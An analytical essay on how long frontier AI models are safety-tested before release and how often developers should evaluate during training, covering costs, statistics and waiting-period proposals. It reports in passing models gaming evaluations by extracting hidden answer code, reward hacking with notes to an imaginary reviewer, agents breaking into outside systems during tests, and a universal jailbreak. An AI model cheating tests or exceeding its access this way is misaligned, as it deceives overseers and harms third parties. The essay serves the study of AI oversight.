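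The best-described case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. Three people told the Washington Post (in a story reprinted by the Sun Journal) that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry the tests to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. GPT-4o was the first major model to go through OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and the testers completed the evaluations in a single week. A representative of the preparedness team said a week had been enough, but acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was not the best way to do it.

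He had expected a tight schedule and had agreed on a fallback plan with company leaders in April. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A bad result would therefore have changed which version customers received, but not necessarily when. The team also held practice runs and booked human evaluators in several cities so that testing could begin as soon as the model was ready. The representative said this cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. OpenAI spent the money partly to avoid a delay, and few cost figures for any part of an evaluation round are public.

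OpenAI did hold back some multimedia features at launch while it continued safety work. The single week covers only the tests under the Preparedness Framework. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that outside red-teamers had been trying versions of GPT-4o since early March, about two and a half months before the launch. (Its author, miclchen, compiled the list with an AI model and only spot-checked it, so its dates need checking against the original documents.) The "six months" reported for GPT-4 and the "a week" reported for GPT-4o may therefore count different kinds of testing. Testing time has probably fallen since GPT-4, but these figures don't show by how much.

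### How long outside testers had

The time developers give outside testers is somewhat easier to compare. The table uses miclchen's list, which includes only models with a disclosed testing duration. Apollo Research tests models for deception, and SecureBio works on biological risks.

| Model and release date | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
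| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks, depending on the source |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

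These testing times haven't fallen steadily. METR had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 but three weeks with GPT-5 the following summer. It had at least two weeks with o3, though the press reported "days" for that model and other groups may have had less time than METR.

These evaluation periods are still short by the standards regulators have begun to set. Under the European Union's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. The GPT-5 evaluation came closest, because METR received its first checkpoint four weeks before the release, although METR gave OpenAI preliminary results after about three weeks.

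Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that testers with more time can design tests for the particular model, fix the ones that break and run them again. But the developer has to assign staff to oversee a longer evaluation, and may have to delay the model's release. Charnock and colleagues think standard procedures and a dedicated contact person would reduce the burden on staff.

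METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows why testers may need to repair their tests. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated that the model could complete half of all software tasks that take a person about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, or more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR considered neither number robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the general trend to conclude that the model couldn't fully automate AI research. Extra days would have helped only if METR could have used them to build tasks that the model couldn't cheat on.

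Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model without waiting for outside testers, though both could have waited. Apollo Research received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the release. It decided not to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken a significant amount of time to develop, and Anthropic released the model without one. Two months later, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a method of getting around its safeguards, after six hours of expert effort. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but that AISI was unable to verify the final version of the safeguards.

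If a developer gave outsiders 20 business days with the final model instead of one week, it would have to release the model up to three weeks later. It could avoid some of this delay by giving them a nearly finished checkpoint while it prepared for the launch. OpenAI has defended this practice, saying its checkpoints are almost identical to the final models, while a former technical employee called it bad practice. How much the checkpoint differs from the final model depends on how much training it has left.

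On this evidence, companies have cut testing short to meet a release date more often than they have postponed a release for testing. The evidence is probably one-sided, though, because employees complain to journalists about rushed tests, while a company that holds a model back for two weeks to finish testing may never mention it.

### The interruptions to training in 2026

OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over its cyber capabilities.

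In July, during a hacking evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped all workloads in its research clusters in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, and checked each one before allowing it to resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it secured its research environments and expanded monitoring.

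On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the highest level of cyber capability in its framework. Models at this level need strong safeguards during development as well as at release, so OpenAI kept a significant number of Astra workloads paused until it could move them to more secure systems. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted that run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place.

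OpenAI wrote that its new standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figures for either. The statement refers to the engineering work of securing its research environments, so it isn't evidence that evaluation rounds are expensive or cause delays.

The hold on the largest run is harder to classify. On 18 August, OpenAI said the run was waiting while it did smaller-scale training and evaluations to study the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. The run was therefore partly waiting for test results, much as it would under a strictly incremental schedule, but OpenAI did these tests in response to new risks, not because a set interval had passed. In its August and September posts, OpenAI didn't say when the hold began, or how much of it was spent on evaluation and how much on security.

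Security problems held up testing too. Members of OpenAI's technical staff said at the Black Hat security conference that the company was slowing its tests while it upgraded its security practices, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). That summer, Anthropic also paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly its own, after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during testing, as it explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Testers need a secure place to run a model that can do damage during an evaluation, and a developer without one may miss its next testing deadline even if its tests and staff are ready.

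Anthropic also paused training for several weeks in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August. The pause came only after something had gone wrong, and Anthropic later wrote that its auditing before release had not revealed misalignment of this severity.

An interruption earlier in the year gives a better idea of how much delay a check during training can cause. In February, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. The model was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning, returned to a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared and changed the training environments. A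 year earlier, the company hadn't detected similar behaviour in Claude 3.7 Sonnet until late in training. Frequent checks take time, but they can also save it, because developers who find a fault early have less training to repeat.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those it was using. Freezing changes is different from stopping training for a month. Around the same time, it began moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. If each engineer cost $25,000 to $50,000 a month, the reassignment would have cost $3.75 million to $7.5 million a month, not counting the product features the engineers would otherwise have built. This was mostly a cost of improving safeguards.

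### The price of an idle cluster

None of these companies disclosed what its pauses cost, but the price of idle chips gives a rough idea. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of them, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If N chips wait for d days, at a price of p dollars per chip-hour, the cost is

24 · N · p · d · s

where s is the share of the chips' value that the developer loses. If the chips do nothing, s is 1. If the developer can use 90% of their value for other work, s is 0.1.

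A completely idle cluster of 100,000 chips costs $200,000 an hour, or $4.8 million a day, assuming each chip costs $2 an hour. The $2 is a round number for illustration. At $4, all the costs would double.

At this rate, a complete evaluation round costs as much as an hour and a half of idle time at the low estimate of $292,500, and less than four days' worth at the high estimate of $17.2 million. So if a run has to stop, a developer should be willing to spend heavily on more testers and more parallel computing to shorten the wait.

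The next table applies this price to the hypothetical 100-day run, which would itself cost $480 million. The table assumes that training stops and all the chips sit idle during every round except the last, which takes place after the run ends.

| Interval | Pauses during the run | Cost if each lasts a week | Cost if each lasts 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 1 | $33.6 million | $144 million |
| 2x | 3 | $100.8 million | $432 million |
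| 1.5x | 6 | $201.6 million | $864 million |

The length of a round matters as much as the interval. Three one-week pauses take less time than one 30-day pause, so a developer able to cut its rounds from 30 days to a week could move from a 4x interval to a 2x interval and still lose less time. With 30-day rounds, a 2x interval would nearly double both the length and the cost of the run.

These figures are upper limits on the cost of the chips, because a large developer nearly always has other work for them, such as serving customers or running smaller experiments. If the developer recovered 90% of the chips' value this way, the three one-week pauses would cost about $10 million. OpenAI continued smaller-scale work while its largest run was on hold, so it presumably recovered some of the value. How much a developer can recover depends partly on whether other jobs are ready to start and can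 run on the same hardware under the same security rules.

The formula leaves out what the company loses by getting its new model later. Three one-week pauses delay the finished model by 21 days even if every chip stays busy. The company loses three weeks of sales of the better model, and its researchers wait three weeks longer to use it.

### The argument from competition

In the third version of its policy, Anthropic argues against pausing alone because of this lost time. If one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others went ahead without strong protections, Anthropic says, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and to influence what happens. Anthropic added in July 2026 that this situation had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare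 for.

OpenAI had already made a narrower allowance for competition in its April 2025 framework. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that the company reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided the adjustment did not increase overall risk.

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the work on version 3, defended the change mainly by arguing that the old policy might have required a long pause. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and the old policy seemed to require security against state-backed attackers by then. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this in time without stopping development, perhaps for years, or limiting it just as severely.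 He thought some companies close behind would treat such a pause as an opportunity.

Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would persuade anyone of the danger. Anthropic had put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out the danger. Nine months later, and after a large randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky argued that a company that stopped work while the evidence was this unclear would look as if it were raising a false alarm.

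He also said he felt enormous pressure on Anthropic to find that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, because finding that it had could force the company to pause. He didn't think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. But people applying a rule with severe consequences have a reason to interpret the evidence favourably, and if a test holds up a launch, they also have a reason to finish it quickly.

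Critics objected that Anthropic was announcing that it would be the first to abandon cooperation, which could encourage others to do the same. They also suggested that a pause by a leading company could be a credible warning and lead governments to act. Some asked why Anthropic hadn't kept the old commitment and openly used its escape clause if necessary. Karnofsky replied that a developer is more persuasive in calling for a general slowdown while it is near the front, and that using the clause would probably alarm nobody. He accepted that pausing alone might sometimes be right, but didn't want to commit to it in advance. One commenter had expected the weaker commitments and was more troubled by Karnofsky's position on government regulation, which they saw as shirking responsibility.

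The critics are right that if every company waits for the others, nobody has a reason to go first. Anthropic has partly addressed this by committing to follow its stricter recommendations when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so too. That requires information about rivals' models and safeguards, which Karnofsky himself says is very hard to get.

Competition is also a strong reason to avoid an open-ended pause, but a much weaker reason to avoid waiting for a short evaluation. If a rival's effective compute grows 9x a year, it grows by about 4% in a week, 9% in two weeks, 20% in 30 days and 81-fold in two years. A developer that stopped for years to build better security would fall far behind, as Karnofsky feared, but one that waited a week for a test result would lose very little. Over six one-week pauses, the rival's compute would grow by a total of 29%, and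 the developer could continue its other research in the meantime.

In February 2026, Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. In August, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, partly because of its own framework's rules for Critical models, but still released Astra on 3 September. This was only a limited test of his view, since a few weeks may not be the kind of slowdown he meant. Anthropic was also interrupting some of its training at the time, so OpenAI's pause doesn't show what happens to a company that stops while its main rivals carry on.

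Anthropic has since called for a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to pace itself. If all the leading developers stopped for tests at the same multiples of effective compute, none would fall far behind the others by waiting. But each would need to know that the others had stopped, and outsiders still have no agreed way to measure when a model has reached a given multiple.

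## Whether the intervals could be shorter

If a developer tested whenever effective compute doubled, or grew by half or by a quarter, testers might still be working on one round when the next was due. The total cost would rise with the number of rounds, and the difference between successive models' scores might be too small to distinguish from noise. No developer has published figures that show whether such a schedule would be practical, so most of what follows is arithmetic based on the hypothetical 100-day run and the illustrative budget for a round.

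### Time: when rounds begin to overlap

If one team has to finish each round before the next begins, a round that takes d days and starts when a constant-speed run is T days old sets a lower limit on the interval, m:

m ≥ 1 + d/T

On day 50, halfway through the run, the shortest possible interval is 1.28x with a two-week round and 1.84x with a six-week round. It would be 1.14x with a one-week round, which is roughly the time outside testers get. In miclchen's list, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had a one-week window for Claude Opus 4.5, including at least two or three days of red-teaming. The European Code of Practice describes 20 business days as appropriate, which is 28 calendar days and would need an interval of at least 1.56x. An interval of 1.25x is therefore possible on day 50 if a round takes about as long as outside testers have had, but not if it takes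 28 days. Outside testers also receive a model that the developer has already prepared, whereas the developer's own round includes the preparation.

The limit is tightest early in the run. With a 1.25x interval, the first round would begin just before day 8 and the next one less than two days later. The developer learns little from these early rounds, because its new model has only just overtaken the last one it tested.

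A single team could do better by running rounds back to back instead of spacing them by a fixed multiple. It could begin two-week rounds on days 23, 37, 51, 65 and 79, then test the finished model on day 100. The first results would arrive on day 37, half a day before the 6x buffer would run out in the worst case. The steps between rounds would shrink from 1.6x to about 1.2x. This schedule takes six rounds and leaves 21% of the run's compute between the last two, while the 1.5x schedule takes seven rounds and leaves 29%.

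Extra teams also help. If n teams take turns, the condition becomes

m ≥ (1 + d/T)^(1/n)

With two teams, the shortest interval for a six-week round on day 50 falls from 1.84x to 1.36x, and with three it falls to 1.23x. But the model then advances another interval or two before anyone reports on the first, so the developer tests often but doesn't wait for the results before continuing. It could instead pause the run for each round. At an interval of 1.25x it would pause 12 times, and with one-week rounds the 100-day run would take 184 days.

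Short intervals are much easier to keep between large runs, when growth is slower. At a steady 9x a year, effective compute takes 115 days to double, 67 days to grow by half and 37 days to grow by a quarter, so even a 28-day evaluation round would fit within the shortest of these intervals.

### Cost: what the extra rounds add

In the illustrative budget, the repeated cost of a round is $242,500 in the low case and $15.7 million in the high case, for a training run that costs $1 billion. The table multiplies these by the number of rounds in the 100-day run. The last column gives the cost of training each unfinished checkpoint a little further with a falling learning rate, again assuming that this takes 5% of the compute used up to that checkpoint.

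| Interval | Rounds | Low case | High case | Extra training for checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 2 | $0.5 million | $31 million | $12.5 million |
| 2x | 4 | $1.0 million | $63 million | $44 million |
| 1.5x | 7 | $1.7 million | $110 million | $97 million |
| 1.25x | 13 | $3.2 million | $204 million | $212 million |

In the low case, the tests cost almost nothing compared with the training run, even at a 1.25x interval. But the extra training at that interval uses about a fifth as much compute as the run itself. In the high case, a developer would spend more than $400 million on the tests and extra training combined, or over 40% of the cost of the run. At a 2x interval, that share would fall to about 11%.

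Those high-case totals are partly unrealistic, because the budget assumes that a high-case round occupies 30 people for two months. On day 50, a two-month round needs an interval of at least 2.2x, so a developer with one such team would be limited by time before money.

### Noise: when a step is too small to see

Suppose a checkpoint answers half of 500 pass-fail questions correctly. A different set of 500 equally hard questions would give a slightly different score. The standard error, the usual measure of this variation, is √(0.5 × 0.5/500), or 2.2 percentage points. When two checkpoints are compared, both scores vary, so the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, about 3.2 points. Researchers conventionally treat a difference as real when it is at least about twice its standard error, or about 6 points here. A true difference of 6 points would pass this test only half the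 time. The true difference would have to be about 9 points to give an 80% chance of detection.

Whether a step raises the score by 6 points depends on the test. If a fourfold increase in effective compute adds 12 points, and the score rises evenly with each doubling, then a 2x step adds 6 points, a 1.5x step 3.5 points and a 1.25x step 1.9 points. For the expected gain to reach the conventional threshold for statistical significance, testers would need about 530 questions at 2x, 1,600 at 1.5x and 5,100 at 1.25x. Gains can be this small in practice. The two *EngGPT2* checkpoints were 37% apart in training steps but only 1.3 points apart on general knowledge, a difference a 500-question test would probably have missed.

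Adding questions helps slowly, since testers need four times as many to halve the noise. They gain more by giving both checkpoints the same questions and comparing the answers one by one. Questions that both checkpoints pass, or both fail, then cancel out, and the luck of drawing an easy or hard set largely disappears. If the checkpoints disagree on a share q of n questions, the standard error of the difference is about

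√(q/n)

With 500 questions and disagreement on 10% of them, the standard error of the paired difference is 1.4 points, so a difference of 2.8 points is enough to distinguish a change from sampling noise. The 1.5x step in the example would then need only about 310 questions, and the 1.25x step about 1,000. Pairing takes little extra work, because testers usually repeat the same questions. But the prompts and tools have to stay the same too. A team that has improved its elicitation since the last round must run the older checkpoint again with the new methods, or it will mistake the effect of better elicitation for an improvement in the model.

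This problem is worse for agent tests because they contain so few tasks. With 20 very long tasks, and without pairing results by task, two checkpoints scoring near 50% would have to differ by about 31 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Repeating each task reduces the random variation in its score, but not the variation that comes from the choice of tasks.

A safety team mainly needs to know whether the model has reached the warning level, which it can tell without seeing every step of the model's progress. Frequent testing still makes false alarms more likely, because each round is another chance for noise to cause one. If a harmless model has a 5% chance of setting off a false alarm in each round, the chance of at least one is 19% over four rounds and 49% over 13. The real figures would be lower, because repeated tests share questions and their errors tend to repeat.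 Testers can guard against false alarms by repeating any test that gives a worrying result, with new questions, before anyone stops the run. They can also fit a trend through all the checkpoints, which is more informative than comparing any two of them.

### What a developer gets for shorter steps

The safety buffer has to be larger than the interval multiplied by the model's growth during testing and by any error in elicitation. A shorter interval therefore lets the developer shrink the buffer, or keep the buffer and tolerate larger errors. The next table assumes the model grows by half during testing.

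| Interval | Smallest buffer with perfect elicitation | Time from warning to danger at 9x a year | Elicitation error a 6x buffer can absorb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 6x | 9.8 months | None |
| 2x | 3x | 6.0 months | 2x |
| 1.5x | 2.25x | 4.4 months | 2.7x |
| 1.25x | 1.9x | 3.4 months | 3.2x |

A smaller buffer means fewer false alarms from models that have passed the warning level but are still far from dangerous. A model that finishes training at a quarter of the dangerous level sets off the alarm with a 6x buffer but not with a 3x buffer. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, such an alarm could halt training while the company worked out whether the test had been too cautious. But a smaller buffer also gives the developer less warning. Security that takes a year to build won't be ready in six months, let alone three and a half.

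Shortening the interval from 4x to 2x brings most of the benefit. It halves the necessary buffer, while going from 1.5x to 1.25x cuts the buffer by only a sixth, because the growth during testing stays the same. Below 2x, a developer would usually gain more from faster evaluation rounds than from even shorter intervals.

Very short intervals also leave less time for each round. At 1.25x, a team has a quarter as many days per round as it has at 2x, unless other teams take alternate rounds.

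### Making each round cheaper

The simplest way to save money is to run quick tests at every checkpoint and the full set only after a warning, as Anthropic's first policy allowed. On the 1.25x schedule, 11 quick rounds at the low-case price of $5,000 for agent tests and two full rounds at the high-case price would cost about $31.5 million. That is only slightly more than testing on the 4x schedule and less than a sixth of the cost of 13 full rounds.

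This relies on the quick tests catching worrying checkpoints. Repeating a quick test may add almost nothing, because the same test tends to miss for the same reason, for instance because the model refuses the questions or the format doesn't suit it. If a test misses a worrying checkpoint one time in five, two in a row would both miss it one time in 25 only if their errors were independent. Developers would need to run an occasional full round even when the quick tests raise no warning, to find out what those tests miss. The saving also shrinks as models become more dangerous. Once a model does well on every quick test, each checkpoint needs a full round, and the developer is back to running 13 of them.

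Automation makes the quick tests possible. When OpenAI introduced its scalable evaluations in April 2025 to allow more frequent testing, it kept the expert-led deep dives to make sure that the automated tests were "measuring the right things". This is sensible, but the announcement did not compare the automated results with the experts' findings. It is therefore evidence that OpenAI could test more often, but not that the frequent tests were accurate. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is a reason for caution, because the model's cheating distorted its scores and more automated runs would only have produced more distorted scores.

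Short intervals also make it easier to reuse elicitation. Two checkpoints 1.25x apart are likely to respond to much the same prompts, tools and fine-tuning recipe, so testers can prepare these once and apply them to several checkpoints. If the recipe brings out about the same share of each model's ability, comparisons between checkpoints will be fair even when every score is too low, but the estimated distance to the dangerous level will still be wrong by the same factor each time. Testers would have to start again when the type of training changes, especially when reasoning training begins, and probably every few rounds even if it doesn't. Fine-tuning accounts for $10 million of the $15.7 million high-case budget, so reusing elicitation may be the largest saving available. There is little public evidence on how well a recipe carries over from one frontier checkpoint to the next.

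A developer could use forecasts to decide which rounds of testing to skip. Suppose a checkpoint scores 40% on a test with a warning level of 60%, and earlier checkpoints gained about 3.5 points with each 1.5x step. Even at twice that rate, the model would need nearly three more steps to reach the warning level, so the developer could reasonably skip the next two rounds and test again at the third. Anthropic promised in 2023 to forecast its models' capabilities before each training run, including how likely the model was to reach the next safety level. It described the forecasts as information for executives and the board, not as hard commitments, and didn't offer them as a substitute for testing.

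Relying heavily on forecasts is risky. Anthropic admitted a year later that it couldn't predict safety buffers with confidence, and a forecast that assumes smooth progress will miss a sudden jump, which is one of the main things frequent testing is meant to catch. A cautious developer could use forecasts to postpone the slow tests and still run the quick ones at every checkpoint.

### Tests that can't keep up

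Human trials are the hardest tests to repeat often. Testers have to recruit a new group each time, because people who have done a task once are better at it the second time. That also rules out the pairing that works well for questions. With 50 people in each group and success rates near 50%, the groups have to differ by about 20 points before the result is convincing. Detecting a 6-point difference would take more than 500 people in each group. A developer can use a trial with 50 people per group to find out whether a model is a great help to novices, but not to distinguish one checkpoint from another 1.5x further on.

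Tasks that take a model days also limit how short a round can be. At the speed of the Claude Opus 4.6 run that Bowley describes, a billion tokens would take more than four days, and AISI expects week-long tasks to need billions. Testers with more chips can run many attempts at once, but they can't make one attempt finish sooner. If they discover on the fourth day that a tool was broken, they have to start again. Expert red-teaming is similarly limited by when people are available.

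Some failures appear only when people use the model for real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw failures that the company's existing pre-deployment tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from what it had learned, and added monitoring of the model's whole course of action before restoring limited access. Running the old tests twice as often would probably not have revealed those failures, since the tests didn't cover them.

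A developer can therefore run automated tests at a short interval and everything else at a much longer one. It then needs to say which tests each interval covers, or outsiders will assume that a round "every 2x" includes work that happens once a year.

### Frequency against sensitivity

In 2023 Anthropic suggested that higher risk might warrant either testing at every doubling of compute or using a larger buffer. Halving the interval gives testers much the same room for error as doubling the buffer, but doubling the buffer makes developers stop earlier and so leads to more unnecessary stops. Hauke Hillebrandt also proposed in 2023 that developers test more often as models grow. Testing at a fixed multiple of compute does the opposite in absolute terms, because the amount of compute between two rounds grows with the model.

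Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, offer a simple mathematical model of testing that helps to show what frequency can and can't achieve. They place danger on a single scale from 0 to 10. AI systems climb one unit in each time step, and the threshold that evaluators care about is at 5. Each suite of tests has a detection rate, k, which measures how readily it reveals that a system has reached a given level. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level that any test has detected. If the detection rate is constant, the chance that nobody has noticed the crossing by the time the system is x units past the threshold is

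exp(−k · x)

Bova and colleagues compare two suites, one with four times the detection rate of the other. The more sensitive suite detects the crossing after 0.5 time steps on average. The less sensitive one takes 1.5 time steps on average, and it misses the crossing altogether in just under 10% of cases.

The difference grows when evaluators neglect the more dangerous levels. In another scenario, the detection rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody had the resources to build harder tests. The initially more sensitive suite still misses the crossing about 10% of the time, while the other misses it 40% of the time. If evaluators instead concentrate on levels beyond 6 and neglect those just after the threshold, the average delay grows by about one time step. Bova and colleagues conclude that evaluators should divide their effort between tests near the current frontier and tests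 for more severe dangers.

The formula does not include the number of rounds. Bova and colleagues assume that a system repeating a test will get the same result, so a new round adds information only about levels the system has newly reached. Under that assumption, more frequent rounds shorten only the wait for the next test. If evaluators test once per time step, the next test comes half a step after a crossing, on average. Testing twice as often would save a quarter of a step, while quadrupling the detection rate saves a whole step.

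Bova and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration, so that comparison is not a sound basis for setting a budget. They also leave out false alarms, and their assumption about repeated tests is too pessimistic, since a second noisy test adds some information. Still, their model supports Anthropic's 2024 argument that better tests can be more valuable than frequent ones. The paper also suggests a drawback of haste that the budget leaves out. It lists motivated reasoning as a barrier to good testing, in which people dismiss an early warning as a false positive and then spend their effort justifying the dismissal. Bova and colleagues consider this common under tight deadlines, and nearly every deadline in a 1.25x schedule is tight.

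On these figures, an interval of 2x seems realistic for a developer whose models are close to a threshold. It requires four rounds of tests in the 100-day run, gives one team enough time for most tests after the first few weeks, and leaves room for a twofold error in elicitation. An interval of 1.5x or less makes sense mainly for automated tests on shared questions, while slower tests run at wider intervals.

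### Waiting before a company uses its own model

A developer could also keep its testing schedule unchanged and wait a fixed time before using a new model in its own research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made speed limits of this kind one of five principles for legislation. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor without human involvement. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he proposed an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. During that time, a company could use a much more capable model for safety work but not to develop the next frontier models.

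Anthropic adopted a shorter version for itself as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't apply the model to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", a commitment quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Anthropic also postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Diario TI reports that Amodei said the postponement wasn't a response to any incident.

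The case for such a wait rests on the risks of internal use. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a company's own use of a powerful model could pose unacceptable risks of misuse or misalignment, so testing only before public release comes too late. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, argues that a misaligned AI with full control of AI research could pass its aims on to its successors, so people may no longer be able to intervene by the time a company tests a successor for release. The post therefore opposes delaying public release unless the company also delays development and internal use. It favors publicly releasing models that are nearly able to automate AI research before companies use them for that research.

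A waiting period is easier to check than an evaluation interval. An outsider who knows when training ended and when research use began can tell whether the company kept its promise, without measuring effective compute. Testers also know how long they have. Fourteen days is longer than most recent outside evaluations have lasted, though it is half the time the European Code describes as appropriate, and a 60-day wait might leave time for a small human trial. But the wait begins only after training, so it doesn't address a dangerous ability that appears halfway through a run. METR also points out that thieves can steal the weights of a model that nobody is using. Nor does a wait guarantee that anyone tests the model. Amodei relies on another of his principles for that, under which companies would assess a new frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security whenever they begin training it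 or using it internally.

Faster progress also affects the two rules differently. A multiple of effective compute is reached sooner, so the testers have to work faster. A waiting period stays the same length but covers more progress. At 9x growth a year, effective compute grows by 9% in 14 days and 44% in 60 days. At 81x, Anthropic's example of doubled progress, it grows by 18% in 14 days and slightly more than doubles in 60 days.

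The wait is less disruptive than pausing a training run, because the chips can do other jobs and researchers can keep using the previous model. For the same reason, it may achieve little. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's latest simulation of how AI research accelerates as AI takes over more of it. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, since research continued with a model that was only slightly behind. Amodei had written that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposal in its current form wouldn't provide that much time. Their figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, but their explanation for the short delay seems sound as long as each new model is only a modest improvement on the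 last.

Häggström thinks a 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once AI begins to improve itself, an assumption he considers optimistic, and six 14-day waits total 84 days. He wants companies to stop rather than slow down slightly, so a 60-day wait would presumably not satisfy him either.

The argument from competition applies here too. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that each week a company waits gives rivals another week to release a better model. This argument applies only partly to Anthropic's commitment, which restricts research use of the model but not its sale. But if Anthropic sells the model during the wait, rivals can use it in their own research while Anthropic can't. *Beware delaying public deployment* treats faster AI research by other companies as perhaps the biggest drawback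 of public release, and suggests that safeguards against using the model for such research could reduce it. A legal rule that covered every frontier developer would help only if it also stopped companies from using each other's new models during the wait.

A ban on all internal use would also have delayed OpenAI's discovery of some failures in its long-running model, which the company found only by using the model internally. Amodei's exemption for safety work would allow some of this use. The AI Futures Project post acknowledges that internal use may help a company judge a model's alignment, but favors using the model for lower-stakes work before AI research.

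Such a rule would also have to define when training ends. Anthropic's 14 days begin "after training", but developers keep post-training their models, and staff may start using an early version long before the final one is ready. Anthropic began using the first version of Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, and had still not released the model to the public four months later. If the period starts only once the final version is trained, a company could use every earlier version for research without waiting.

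## Whether these schedules make scaling incremental in practice

Scaling is incremental if a developer takes small steps and examines the evidence from each one before taking the next. A company can follow an evaluation schedule to the letter without doing this. For any round of tests, a reader can check three things:

- Did the interval limit the size of the step, or would the developer have tested then anyway?
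- Did the round gather evidence on the risk in question?
- Did the next step depend on the result?

### How often an interval has limited a step

Developers usually test a new flagship model before releasing it, whatever their schedule requires, so an interval limits a step only if the model would otherwise grow by more than the permitted amount between releases. Recent releases have come quickly. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4 in May, within the six months its policy allowed, and tested both for help with biological weapons. Effective compute grows by 1.7x in three months at a steady 9x a year, and by 2.3x at 26x a year, so the 4x limit probably didn't force an extra round either. By 2026 the gaps were even shorter. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, noted that OpenAI was deciding whether to release a successor to GPT-6 Astra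 less than a month after the original.

The steps between released models have therefore probably been fairly small, but more because of competition than because of the schedules. Those steps are also weak evidence about models that a company keeps for its own use, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos for at least four months. An evaluation interval would make the most difference for such models and in the middle of a large training run, the cases where developers disclose the least.

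Even a 4x increase in compute between evaluations may be too large. *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* notes that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a 5x increase in compute. It concludes that a model's risks could change within an increase of 3x or less, and that OpenAI's original 2x interval was therefore wiser than Anthropic's 4x, if OpenAI could stick to it.

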